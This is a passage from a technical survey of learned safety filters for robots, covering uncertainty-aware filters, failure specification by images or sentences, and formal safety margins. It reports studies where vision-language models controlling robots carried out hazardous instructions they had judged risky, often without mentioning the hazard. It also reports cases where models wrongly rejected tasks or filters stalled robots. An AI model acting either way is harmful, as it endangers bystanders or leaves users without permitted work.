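where H is a form of entropy, −log ∫ p(z)² dz. The first term measures the total uncertainty, and the second measures the randomness that the individual networks expect. What remains is their disagreement. For two networks that predict a single number with the same spread σ, and whose means are Δ apart, this becomes

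u = log 2 − log(1 + exp(−Δ² / 4σ²))

If the means are equal, u is zero no matter how wide the spread is. If they are 2σ apart, u is 0.38, and u approaches 0.69 as they move further apart.

The networks receive the action as well as the latent state because a hallucinated prediction can look familiar. The teleporting car, for example, ended up in an ordinary safe place. When Seo and colleagues tried a detector that used only latent states, the filter classified 44% of unsafe states as safe; with the ensemble, it misclassified 5%.

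A prediction counts as unfamiliar when its u exceeds a threshold τ. They had no examples of unfamiliar situations to calibrate τ on, so they used held-out recordings of familiar ones, 30 of them for a robot arm playing Jenga. For each recording, they found the value of u that 90% of the steps stayed below. They then sorted the 30 values and set τ to the 28th smallest. With a probability of at least 90%, a new recording of the same kind will have at least 90% of its steps below τ. This limits false alarms in familiar situations. Unlike the conformal calibration described earlier, it does not bound the miss rate, so an unfamiliar prediction can still score below τ.

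The failure classifier's score ℓ then becomes

ℓ̃(z, u) = min{ ℓ(z), κ(τ − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. The new score is negative if the latent state is a known failure or if u is above τ. Seo and colleagues put ℓ̃ into the discounted safety Bellman equation in place of ℓ and solve it in imagined rollouts as before.

The equation keeps the lowest score along a path, so one unfamiliar step now makes the whole path count as a failure, even if the model predicts a safe ending. The equation also gives the filter time to act, because its value function turns negative while the fallback policy can still steer the robot back to familiar situations. An uncertainty detector alone might raise the alarm only when the robot had no familiar action left.

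At run time, the filter refuses an action if u is above τ or if the value of the predicted next state is too low. If even the fallback action has a u above τ, the robot stops and asks for human help. In the Jenga task, the filter kept working when the target block had a new colour, but it stopped the robot when the scene looked very different from the training images.

### A car, a stack of blocks and a Jenga tower

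Seo and colleagues compared UNISafe with the original latent safety filter on a simulated car, using 1,000 recordings of an expert driver who never entered the unsafe set and 50 recordings of random driving. The original filter classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting positions, UNISafe's fallback policy kept the car safe in 82% of runs, while the original's did so in 63%. Across all safe starting positions, the rates were almost the same (97% and 98%). The two filters also became equally accurate when the data included 500 recordings of random driving, so the ensemble helps most when the data are incomplete.

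In another simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top one resting on the bottom one. The researchers used two task policies, one trained by trial and error and the other trained to imitate successful runs.

| Task policy | Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
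| Trial and error | Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trial and error | UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Imitation | None | 52% | 44% | 4% | 0% |
| Imitation | Latent safety filter | 42% | 51% | 7% | 9% |
| Imitation | UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% | 38% |

UNISafe had the fewest failures with both policies, but it replaced more than a third of all actions. With the imitation policy, most of the failures it prevented became unfinished runs instead of successes. It did better in a harder version of the task with varied block sizes, weights and friction, where the imitation policy's success rate rose from 17% to 38%.

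On a real robot arm, the researchers replayed 50 recorded movements that had made a Jenga tower collapse. The tower still collapsed in 82% of runs with the original filter, but in only 8% with UNISafe. UNISafe replaced about 19% of the actions, while the original filter replaced 8%. This is strong evidence that UNISafe can prevent collapses. But every replay was dangerous, so the test doesn't measure how often UNISafe would interrupt a good player.

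### When the whole ensemble is wrong

UNISafe assumes that the networks disagree when the world model is wrong. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption for the type of world model that UNISafe uses. In four simulated tasks, they used the model to predict 50 steps ahead and then carried out the same actions in the simulator.

When the predictions started from an unfamiliar situation, disagreement between the networks was high at first but soon fell to the level seen in familiar situations, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. Berger and colleagues found signs that the predictions were drifting back towards situations common in training, where the networks agree. The models also predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave.

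UNISafe has some protection against this, because it treats a path as unsafe if the disagreement exceeds the threshold at even one step, and the early disagreement could exceed it. But errors also grew in predictions that started from familiar situations, and in those predictions the disagreement stayed low throughout.

John Cao and Somil Bansal give a simpler example in *When World Models Lie*. A simulated car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as it had in training. UNISafe's uncertainty score hardly changed, and the car crashed into an obstacle. All the networks had learned from recordings without slippery ground, so they made the same mistake.

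The filter in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) also failed this test. It becomes more cautious when the value it gave an action is higher than the value it calculates after the next observation. In the slippery area, this difference stayed at zero for several steps. Both values came from a network trained on the same wrong predictions, so they matched while the car moved towards the obstacle.

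### Adapting to errors at run time

Cao and Bansal measure the world model's error directly. After each action, their filter encodes the new observation and calculates the distance e between the resulting latent state and the one the model had predicted. It uses past errors to set a radius q, which the next error should exceed only about 20% of the time. The radius is the 1 − α quantile of the past errors, where α starts at 0.2 and changes after every step:

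new α = α + 0.05 × (0.2 − err)

Here err is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. The first time an error exceeds the radius, α falls from 0.20 to 0.16, which moves the radius from the 80th to the 84th percentile of past errors. Each step without such an error raises α by 0.01. Four of these steps cancel one large error, so the long-run rate of large errors settles at one in five.

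The filter then searches all latent states within distance q of the prediction for the lowest safety value and applies the usual switching rule to it. When the model is accurate, q is small and the filter behaves much like the original. In the slippery area, the error jumped, q grew, and the fallback policy took over early enough to steer the car away.

The radius has an upper limit, set from held-out recordings, because latent states far from the prediction may not correspond to anything real. The filter starts with the radius at this limit and adapts it after observing some errors.

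The hardware test used a robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings under each of three conditions with each of four filters, making 480 runs. Under ordinary conditions, all the filters rescued many of the failed attempts. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, only the adaptive filter and UNISafe still rescued many. In the third condition, the filters received images delayed by ten frames, or about two thirds of a second, and the best of the other filters rescued half as many attempts as the adaptive one. The old images looked familiar, so UNISafe's score stayed below its threshold.

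Because the adaptive filter searches for the worst latent state, it took about 40 ms per step, compared with 17 to 18 ms for the others. This is still fast enough for the arm, which runs at 15 steps a second.

The formal guarantee is weak. It limits how often the error exceeds the radius rather than how often the robot fails. With the settings for the tomato test, there is at least a 75% probability that the error will exceed the radius in at most about 56% of the steps in a ten-second run.

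The method is also reactive, as Cao and Bansal acknowledge, so it can correct only errors that have already appeared. In the braking example, every prediction on the wet road is correct while the car holds its speed, so the radius shrinks. The error appears only once the filter brakes, and by then the car can no longer stop in time. The slippery area was easier because the car's motion changed as soon as the car entered it.

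### When almost everything is unfamiliar

A robot in a home or on a street constantly meets things that were not in its training data. If it treats all of them as dangerous, it may hardly be able to move. Huriot and colleagues object to UNISafe on these grounds, saying it can keep a robot out of new situations that are safe.

The block experiment supports them, since UNISafe replaced 38% of actions and left up to 28% of runs unfinished. Cao and Bansal found a more serious problem in a simulation where an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They made the world model less accurate by feeding it delayed images or changing the length of its time steps. UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of all the filters, but the arm often stalled because the filter kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar and switching to the fallback policy.

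Even in familiar situations, the calibration allows frequent alarms. In the Jenga task, which runs at 15 steps a second, up to 10% of the steps in a typical run may exceed the threshold, an average of up to 1.5 a second.

Seo and colleagues reply that UNISafe responds to a lack of knowledge and ignores ordinary randomness. With the same task policy, a filter using a measure that mixed the two replaced 51% of actions and left 28% of runs unfinished, compared with 38% and 8% for UNISafe. The choice of measure therefore matters, but replacing 38% of actions is still a lot. The test with the recoloured block also shows that not every new sight triggers an alarm. But when the whole tower is arranged differently, UNISafe can at most recognise that and stop. Stopping is sensible for a robot arm at a table but could be dangerous for a car on a motorway.

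In the car experiment, driving off the edge of the map was safe but unfamiliar, so UNISafe would have learned to avoid it. Seo and colleagues therefore switched off the uncertainty penalty there during training, using the car's true position from the simulator. A robot in an unfamiliar building has no comparable information about which new areas are harmless.

Another reply is that the unfamiliar region shrinks as the robot learns. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) describes filters that keep a robot away from both failures and uncertain predictions while it collects data. Training on these data makes more predictions reliable, so the filter can allow more actions. This should work in a warehouse that changes slowly, but the argument is less convincing for a robot that enters a different home every day, because the robot may meet new situations faster than it can learn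 from them.

The adaptive filter avoids much of the problem because it responds to measured errors instead of novelty. In the simulation with the vase, it had the highest success rate under the added errors, although it too left more runs unfinished than under normal conditions. Cao and Bansal point out that the task policy had not learned to resume after an intervention.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a filter that prepares for the worst plausible outcome. When a robot slides a fried egg off a spatula, for example, the egg may land properly or flip over, depending on how much oil is on the spatula. The world model predicts a range of next latent states, and the filter prepares for the worst one. The range excludes unfamiliar latent states, because a filter that prepared for every strange outcome the model could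 produce would block almost every action. On a real robot arm, the filter reduced failures from 44% to 13%. However, the range comes from the training data, so the filter would not prepare for an egg that sticks if every spatula in the recordings was oiled.

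## Telling the filter what counts as failure

Better predictions do not correct a filter's wrong definition of failure. Even with a perfect world model, a latent safety filter would let a robot spill sweets if its failure classifier scored spills as safe. Nakamura and colleagues note that even an exactly solved value function would offer assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. People can define failure by labelling thousands of images, showing the robot one image of what to avoid, or telling it in a sentence.

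### Labelled images

An annotator has to decide when a failure begins. In a test where a robot arm must not topple two red blocks, Nakamura and colleagues counted a block as fallen once it tilted about 33° from upright (within 1 radian of the table). The simulator measured the angle, but a person labelling photographs would have to judge it by eye.

Consistent mistakes in that judgement move the edge of the unsafe set. Suppose the obstacle in the braking example is a hedge, and the annotator marks a crash only once the car is 2 m into it. Every value of V is then 2 m too high. The car brakes at 39 m instead of 41 m and hits the hedge at about 3 m/s. If the annotator instead marks crashes 2 m too early, the car brakes at 43 m and stops 3 m short of the hedge.

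Scattered mistakes matter less, because the classifier averages over similar frames. But its training loss, a margin loss, averages safe and failed frames separately, so each label in the rarer class counts for more. With 90,000 safe frames and 10,000 failed ones, each failure label has nine times the weight of a safe label. If the classifier cannot tell a group of frames apart, it scores them all as failures once more than a tenth of them are labeled as failures. Eleven mistaken failure labels can therefore make it score a hundred safe frames as failures. For it to score a hundred failed frames as safe, about ninety of them would have to be missing their failure labels.

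The Bellman equation then spreads any remaining error to earlier states. If the classifier scores a safe situation as a failure, every state that leads unavoidably to it also joins the unsafe set. Scoring a failure as safe is more dangerous, because the fallback policy can exploit that error, just as it can exploit a wrong prediction by the world model.

Someone also has to produce the failures. Without failed frames, the second average in the loss disappears, and a classifier that labels everything safe gets a perfect score. It is easy to spill sweets 150 times, but nobody could collect car crashes or burns this way. To avoid real damage, failures can be produced in a simulator. For *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) recorded 5,000 simulated attempts at household tasks, 88.6% of which contain a safety violation. They placed a milk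 carton, a wine bottle and a book where a robot arm was likely to hit them, then let π0.5, a vision-language-action model, control the arm. Collecting the data took about five days on one graphics card.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest that a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, could label the failures. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven such models on 500 images, half of which showed a failure. The most accurate, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95% of the safe images but only 56% of the failures. Five of the models labelled almost every image safe. Showing the models ten consecutive images didn't help; the same Gemini model found 38% of the failures.

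Gemini's labeling mistakes are probably not random. When the arm and a bottle overlap in the camera image, it is hard to see whether they are touching, so most of the labels for such frames could be wrong. Random mistakes would matter less, because more than half the labels on any group of failed frames would be correct, and a classifier trained on them could still classify those frames correctly.

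### One image of what to avoid

A classifier trained on labelled images works for only one definition of failure. A robot that sweeps small objects across a table might have to keep them out of a corner in the morning and collect them there in the afternoon. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) trains a single filter for many such constraints. The user selects one by giving the robot an image of what to avoid.

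The encoder turns this image into a latent state z_c. A small network p, the *failure projector*, then converts z_c and the current latent state z into shorter lists of numbers, and the filter compares them:

ℓ(z; z_c) = −sim(p(z), p(z_c))

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A state belongs to the failure set if ℓ is at most a threshold δ. The score also changes gradually as the scene comes to resemble the image, unlike the flat scores that made the original classifier unsuitable for barrier functions.

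Conformal calibration sets δ, which determines the size of the failure set. Engineers collect pairs of images that should count as the same failure, such as two images of a car in positions less than 0.5 m apart. With 99 such pairs and a target miss rate of 10%, δ is the 90th-smallest of their scores. Agrawal and colleagues draw many pairs from the same set of images, so the pairs are not independent and the guarantee is weaker than it looks.

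During training, random images from the recordings serve as constraints, and the value function and fallback policy receive z_c along with z. Changing δ later requires no retraining, because subtracting a constant from ℓ lowers both terms of the Bellman equation, and therefore V, by that constant. The filter can then compare V with δ instead of zero. This comparison is exact only if V is exact, and calibrating ℓ does not correct errors in a learned V.

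Agrawal and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car with 50 constraint images. The table compares it with a filter trained and tested on only one fixed obstacle.

| Filter | Unsafe states classified as safe | Runs in which the fallback policy stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed obstacle | 4.1% | 90.8% |
| AnySafe | 8.2% | 92.4% |
| AnySafe without the projector | 48.0% | 83.6% |
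| AnySafe with only nine typical constraints | 22.1% | 90.4% |

The flexible filter missed twice as many unsafe states as the fixed one, but its fallback policy was just as good. The threshold also worked as intended. With failure sets of radius 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m, slightly more than the radius in each case.

To test AnySafe on a real robot arm, the researchers recorded 30 sweeps that pushed objects towards a forbidden position, then replayed them with the filter on. The objects were too close to that position less than 2% of the time. The researchers also trained three ordinary latent filters for comparison, each for a different part of the table. When the constraint image showed a place between two of these parts, only AnySafe detected the danger.

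Despite its name, AnySafe lets the user choose only among constraints that an engineer has prepared for. For the sweeping task, the projector learned from 300 recordings labelled with the positions of the objects, so it compares positions and little else. Using an image of a broken glass as the constraint would require different labels and a new projector. Agrawal and colleagues also acknowledge that the filter can adapt only to images like those in the world model's training data.

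The projector's short list cannot replace the latent state. When the value function received only that list, the fallback policy kept the car safe in just 50.4% of runs, because the projector had dropped the direction the car was facing.

### A sentence in place of the image

Including a constraint in a robot's instructions does not guarantee that the robot will follow it. When Tabbara and colleagues told π0.5 not to hit or grasp any object, the arm still reached for a bowl and repeatedly hit a box on the way. They therefore trained a separate filter that takes the constraint as a sentence, such as "avoid the wine bottle".

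The filter uses the part of π0.5 that processes images and text. This network takes two camera images, the sentence and the arm's own measurements, and produces 968 vectors of 2,048 numbers. The filter averages these vectors into one latent state. Because the sentence is an input, the same scene has a different latent state for each sentence. A second network learns the safety value of each latent state and action from trials in a simulator, without a world model. The failure score in these trials comes from distances that the simulator measures, because the vision-language models were too unreliable to supply it. The sentence determines which object's distance counts.

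In two of the tasks, the arm has to place a block or wipe a table without touching one or two named objects. In the others, it has to stack blocks in a given order, and the sentence names the next block. The task policy always ignores the sentence. Each cell shows, over 50 scenes, how often the arm broke or followed the constraint, then how much of the task it completed.

| Task and measures | No filter | Separate filter for each constraint | One filter for all sentences |
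|---|---|---|---|
| Place a block: collided / finished | 76% / 100% | 56% / 54% | 46% / 40% |
| Wipe a table: collided / dirt removed | 84% / 62% | 58% / 6% | 72% / 6% |
| Stack three blocks: correct order / finished | 0% / 0% | 74% / 34% | 80% / 52% |
| Stack four blocks: correct order / finished | 0% / 0% | 50% / 2% | 64% / 0% |

The shared filter often did as well as the separate ones, so handling several sentences is not the main difficulty. But a filter that allows collisions in 46% or 72% of runs is not dependable. A version given the exact positions of all objects collided in 48% of the wiping runs instead of 72%, but it still collided in 46% of the block-placing runs, so better vision would not necessarily fix the problem. Tabbara and colleagues found that when two forbidden objects stood close together, the fallback policy could steer away from one and hit the other.

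To test whether the filter was responding to the sentence, one experiment placed two objects in a scene and named only one. The task policy then steered the arm towards each object in turn. In the block-placing task, the arm touched the unnamed object in 74% of runs and the named one in 26%. With objects the filter had not seen in training, such as a moka pot, the figures were 60% and 52%, so the filter barely distinguished between them. In the wiping task, the gap was already small with objects from training, at 18 percentage points, and fell to 14 with new ones.

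New colours caused less trouble. With three blocks, the order was correct in 82% of runs, about the same as with familiar colours, but with four blocks the rate fell from 64% to 44%. When a cube and a cylinder had the same colour, so that only the named shape identified the right one, the rate was 62%. This is weak evidence that the filter could match shapes to their names, because guessing between two blocks would be right about half the time.

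Sometimes the sentence given to the filter misdescribed the scene. For example, the filter was told to let the arm grasp a cube of a certain colour when the scene contained only a cylinder of that colour. It guided the arm correctly by colour in 64% of runs, but whether it should have refused depends on what the user meant.

### Adding the sentence to a map

A wheeled robot can use a simpler method, in which language only edits the failure set of a classical filter. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024), a vision-language model finds the object a person mentions and draws a box around it in the camera image. A depth camera then locates the box on a floor map. The robot adds this area to the failure set and runs Hamilton–Jacobi reachability again, starting from the previous value function to save time. The update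 took about 3 s, since the robot's state has only three variables.

That delay matters if the warning comes late. In a simulated home gym, the robot avoided the exercise area when it received the command after 6 or 9 s, but not after 12 s. The command's wording also affected the size of the forbidden area. It was 0.83 times its true size when the command mentioned the "floormat and weights", but 4.04 times its true size with "exercise station", covering most of the room.

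*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) adds speed limits and safety distances. GPT-4o turns each instruction into a form that lists the type of constraint, the object, the distance to keep and the maximum speeds. It filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. A predictive filter then simulates possible movements and checks them against the map. In simulations with perfect sensors, the robot obeyed 93% to 100% of the instructions, depending on their type. With vague instructions such as "be extra careful near stairs", it reached its goal safely in only 60% of runs, and most of the other runs failed because it ran out of time.

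These numbers are much better than those of Tabbara and colleagues, but a wheeled robot that can stop within a few steps is much easier to protect than an arm among bottles. A person can also inspect the map before the robot moves, and a new object requires no retraining if the vision model recognises its name. However, each constraint has to be a region or a speed limit. A latent filter could in principle learn what "do not spill" means, but Tabbara and colleagues tested only constraints based on distance.

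### A cup and a laptop

Suppose someone wants a robot arm to obey the rule "do not put the cup near the laptop". They could give AnySafe a photograph of the cup beside the laptop, which shows a forbidden arrangement but not which part of it matters. That depends on the labels used to train the projector. If the labels gave the cup's position on the table, the filter would keep the cup away from that spot even after someone moved the laptop to the other end. If they gave the distance between the two objects, the protected area would move with the laptop.

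The sentence makes clear that the rule applies to these two objects wherever they are, but it doesn't specify how close is too close. AnySafe settles this through calibration, and Feng and colleagues use a number in their form. Their form has no field for what the robot is carrying, though, so the robot would have to stay away from the laptop even when its gripper held a dry sponge.

It is unclear from the photograph and the sentence whether an empty cup is allowed, or whether the arm may carry a full one over the laptop on its way elsewhere. The person probably wants to prevent a spill, in which case carrying a full cup over the laptop is more dangerous than putting down an empty one. A filter that followed the sentence literally would allow the arm to carry the full cup over the laptop, because the arm never puts it down.

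### Constraints nobody stated

All these methods make it easy to state a constraint, but someone still has to think of it. A person who mentions the laptop may forget the power strip beside it. Written policies for software agents have the same limitation.

Much of what people leave unsaid is common knowledge, and language models encode a great deal of it. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o which positions and movements would be unsafe for each pair of objects in a scene. For a cup of water and a laptop, its answers ruled out the space above the laptop and required the robot to approach carefully and keep the cup level. They did not restrict a dry sponge in this way. A barrier filter enforced these constraints on a real arm, which violated none of them in 40 trajectories.

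That result measures obedience to the constraints the model produced, not whether they were the right ones. On a separate set of more than 50 constraints written by people, the model found 99% when asked about one pair at a time and 78% when asked about everything at once. Even with separate questions, 40% of the constraints it proposed were unnecessary. The researchers had also reworded their questions until the results were good enough, so the model might do less well on new scenes.

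*Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, a 2026 paper by Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, also takes the task into account. Its vision-language model first decides whether to reject the task outright, as it should when asked to put a metal cup in a microwave. Otherwise it lists pairs of objects and the spatial relation to avoid between them. For example, the arm may move a coffee cup next to a laptop but may not carry it over the laptop. In simulation, the arm finished this task without entering the forbidden space in 60% of runs, compared with 10% for a filter that only avoided collisions.

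Newer models do not always miss fewer hazards. In the same study, GPT-6 missed 3.8% of hazards, GPT-4o 7.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 10.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 23.6% when it had to report hazards through a fixed set of functions. With an ordinary prompt it missed only 0.7%, but it wrongly rejected 10.9% of tasks. The functions cover five relations, such as "above" and "inside", and cannot express a hazard that grows with time, like a pan left on a hotplate.

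A model can also recognize a hazard without acting on that knowledge. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tests models in 91 hazardous household scenes, including one where a cat sits in the path of a closing microwave door. Ten of twelve vision-language models judged more than 87% of the instructions risky when asked directly, but only two refused in more than 70% of episodes when controlling the robot. The models did the most harm when the danger was visible in the image but absent from the instruction. In about half of the harmful episodes, the model never mentioned the hazard or the victim.

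This is a strong reason not to rely on the common sense of the model that controls the robot. It is a weaker argument against a separate filter, because the filter's model only has to answer the direct question, which most of the models answered well. But if the controller and the filter use the same model, they may overlook the same things. Common sense also cannot reveal personal constraints. A model can infer that water damages laptops, but not that a particular rug was a gift and nobody should drive over it.

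One compromise is to keep an explicit list of constraints and add to it over time. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) selects the constraints that apply to each task from a stored list, and adds new ones identified by a model called the Safety Inspector. The paper acknowledges that no fixed list can cover every situation. A growing list can cover more, but only after the Safety Inspector has identified the hazard, and for some hazards that may not happen until there has been an accident. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) instead infers constraints afresh from what the robot sees. This requires no list, but people can't review the constraints in advance.

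## What can be proved about a filter on a latent state

Even if an engineer defines failure correctly and proves that a filter keeps the latent state out of the failure set forever, the proof covers only the latent state, which is a list of numbers, and a learned rule for how it changes. For the proof to hold for the real robot, the latent state has to move roughly as the rule predicts, and real situations that share a latent state have to be about equally safe. Researchers have worked out a safety margin for each condition, but nobody can yet compute these margins rigorously for image-based filters, so much of the practical work uses statistical guarantees instead.

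### A margin for errors in the latent dynamics

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, derived the first margin. Let φ(z) be a barrier function on latent states. According to the learned dynamics, the filter never lets φ fall faster than αφ. Let ε be the largest difference between the latent state's true rate of change and the predicted one, over every situation the proof covers. If φ changes by at most L per unit of change in z, the true rate of change of φ satisfies

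dφ/dt ≥ −αφ − Lε

When φ has dropped to −Lε/α, the right-hand side is zero and φ can't fall any further. The model error can therefore push φ below zero by at most Lε/α, and an engineer can compensate by making the barrier stricter by that amount.

In their example, one car must stay at least 4.5 units away from another. The encoder reduces the six numbers for the cars' positions and headings to three. An unknown disturbance pushes the controlled car at a speed of up to 1. With L = 1 and α = 2, the margin is 0.5, so the filter enforces a distance of 5 units. In a simulation where the disturbance always pushed the cars together, the controlled car reached its goal without coming closer than 4.5 units to the other car.

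Lutkus and colleagues designed that encoder by hand, so they knew ε exactly. They also trained an encoder for a pole on a cart, to study stability instead of safety. They measured how far the system was from balance with a function similar to φ, and their analysis covered values up to 6.71. Within that range, they could guarantee only that the value would settle below 3.13, although in simulation the system settled much closer to balance. Even this guarantee rests on an estimate, because they measured the model error at a finite number of points, and the largest error measured is only a lower bound on ε. They leave camera images to future work.

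The theorem treats a latent state as safe only if every situation that maps to it is safe. For example, if a hot pan and a cold pan look alike, the latent state they share counts as unsafe. If every latent state includes an unsafe situation, none is safe and the theorem doesn't apply.

### How much safety varies within one latent state

Mootz and colleagues derived the second margin. Let h(x) be the true safety of a real state x, negative in the failure set. For each latent state z, they choose one real state x_z as a reference and define the *fiber defect*:

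D(z) = largest value of h(x_z) − h(x) among the reachable states x that share z

A fiber is the set of states that share a latent state. Suppose the wax in a pan must stay below 72°C, and h is 72 minus the temperature. If the reference pan is at 20°C and an identical-looking pan could be at 90°C, the fiber defect is 52 − (−18) = 70. If the hotplate can't heat the pan above 60°C, the defect is only 52 − 12 = 40. The overlap measure described earlier counts the safe actions that an encoder mixes up with hazards, whereas the fiber defect measures how much less safe the real situation could be than the reference.

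If φ(z) is never higher than h at the reference state, then

h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Lε/α + D̄)

where D̄ is the largest defect of any reachable latent state. The right-hand side is negative, so the bound alone doesn't guarantee safety. The filter has to keep φ above Lε/α + D̄. Model errors can then bring φ down to D̄ at worst, which still leaves h at zero or above. The engineer also has to check that the barrier condition holds at this stricter boundary.

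The simplest example that Mootz and colleagues give has two variables:

dx₁/dt = u, dx₂/dt = x₁ − a·x₂

The encoder keeps x₁ and drops x₂, so z = x₁, but the true safety function is h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂. Suppose the action u is always zero, x₁ is 0.5, and x₂ starts between −0.5 and 0.8. The filter's barrier, φ = 1 − z, then stays at 0.5. The latent dynamics are exact, so the first margin is zero. With x₂ = 0 as the reference, the outcome depends on a, which determines how strongly x₂ is damped. If a is positive, x₂ approaches 0.5/a.

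| a | Highest x₂ | Fiber defect | Lowest true safety | Value of φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 or less | no limit | infinite | no limit | 0.5 |

For a = 0.8, x₂ settles at 0.625, so it never exceeds 0.8, its highest possible starting value. The system is safe in the first row and can fail in the third, even though the latent state and the model's error are the same in both.

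### When a lossy encoder still allows a certificate

A *certificate* is a function of the latent state that never overstates true safety. In the example, no certificate exists if a is negative. Take a = −1 and x₁ = 0, and compare a run that starts with x₂ = 0 to one that starts with x₂ = 0.01. The latent state is zero throughout both runs, so any function of it has the same constant value in both. True safety stays at 1 in the first run, but in the second it falls to about −109 after ten seconds and keeps falling without limit, so any constant value would eventually overstate it.

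This impossibility depends on three properties of the discarded variable. It leaves no trace in the latent state, it grows instead of settling down, and it can reduce safety without limit. If one of these is missing, the engineer may still have a way out:

- If x₂ also affects how x₁ moves, a filter with a memory can work it out from the history of latent states. When the effect is weak, this amplifies noise, because the calculation divides by the strength of the effect.
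- If x₂ settles down, the fiber defect is finite and the filter can allow for it.
- If safety falls by at most 0.5 however large x₂ gets, lowering the barrier by 0.5 is enough.

For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, a certificate exists if and only if safety doesn't depend on any hidden variable that grows. An engineer can check this before training a filter, but no comparable test exists for image encoders.

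They also trained 60 small encoders for a cart that has to stay on its track while balancing a pole. Half had an extra training objective that required the cart's position to be recoverable from the latent state. This reduced the median estimated fiber defect from 0.803 to 0.032. The average prediction error of the latent dynamics was higher with the extra objective (1.29 compared with 0.96), so choosing encoders by prediction error alone could easily have led to the wrong ones.

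With the extra objective, 29 of 30 encoders left some region where the estimated margins still allowed a guarantee, compared with none of the 29 usable encoders without it. The count with the objective depends heavily on α, because the model-error margin is Lε/α. At α = 1, only three of the 30 encoders left such a region. The counts are also a poor guide to how the controllers behaved, since 59 of the 60 kept the cart on the track. All the encoders received the true physical state, and the margins came from samples, so none of these results is a proof about a particular encoder.

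### Checking a whole set of states

A filter can also be wrong because its estimate of the current state is imprecise. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Points to Sets*, pass a whole set of possible states through the encoder and check the worst one. They describe the set as a *zonotope*, a shape made by adding a few line segments to a central point. For a barrier of the form φ(z) = w·z + b, the lowest value over a zonotope with centre c and segments g₁, g₂, … is

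φ(c) − (|w·g₁| + |w·g₂| + …)

The calculation never underestimates the set, even after several layers of the encoder.

The method was tested on a simulated drone that has to carry a hanging load through a gate. An encoder reduces the drone's 16 state variables to eight, and three barriers cover vertical clearance, sideways clearance and how hard the load swings. With this method, the drone got through in all five test scenarios. It got through in one when the filter checked only the central estimate, and in two when the filter subtracted a fixed margin of 0.031.

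The fixed margin did poorly because the uncertainty affects the three barriers differently. On average, the worst-case value was 0.070 below the central estimate for vertical clearance but only 0.006 below it for the swing. If the central estimate for vertical clearance is 0.05, that average gap puts the worst case at −0.02, but subtracting the fixed margin leaves 0.019, so the filter accepts.

Five runs are few, and the method doesn't yet give a proof about the drone. A proof would need the same bound on model error as the theorem of Lutkus and colleagues, and the largest error that Wu and colleagues measured near the gate was 2.46. For a proof of vertical clearance, the filter would have to allow for about 2.69, but it allowed for 0.36. Mootz and colleagues also point out that better sensors shrink the set of possible states but don't reduce the fiber defect, which comes from the encoder.

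### Planning with calibrated errors

Conformal calibration replaces the model's largest possible error with a bound that its error seldom exceeds. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a planner that works from camera images. The planner chooses the robot's actions itself instead of correcting another policy's.

They first collect recorded transitions and compute the error e between each actual next latent state and the predicted one. Each error gets the score

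r = eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e

where Σ describes how large the errors usually are in each direction. With a single latent variable, r would be the squared error divided by its usual squared size. If the whole plan may fail with probability δ over T steps, each step gets δ/T. The threshold q is the score that new transitions should exceed with at most this probability. In a task with a 10% limit and ten steps, q is roughly the 99th percentile. All errors with r ≤ q form an ellipsoid, and the planner prepares for every error inside it.

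The planner then calculates how far such errors could push the robot off its plan, while also designing corrections to shrink them. Suppose a gripper has to stay below 9 cm, each step can add an error of 1 cm, and the corrections halve any existing error. After one, two and three steps, the gripper could be 1, 1.5 and 1.75 cm above its planned height, so the plan has to stay below 8, 7.5 and 7.25 cm. The real planner tightens the limit on a failure classifier's score in the same way. Like UNISafe, it also avoids unfamiliar latent states.

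The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the latent state will stay within the calculated range for the whole plan. It assumes that the new errors are exchangeable with the recorded ones and treats the latent dynamics near the plan as linear. The failure classifier needs separate calibration on images that violate the constraint, to limit how often it scores a new violation as safe.

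Nath and colleagues tested the planner in three simulated tasks. In the first, a two-joint arm has to avoid a range of angles. In the second, a gripper carrying a cube has to stay below 9 cm. In the third, two arms move a rope over an obstacle. They compared the planner with a latent reachability filter like the one Nakamura and colleagues developed, and with Latent Policy Barrier, which penalises plans that stray from safe recordings. Each cell shows the share of runs that obeyed the constraint, followed by the share that also reached the goal.

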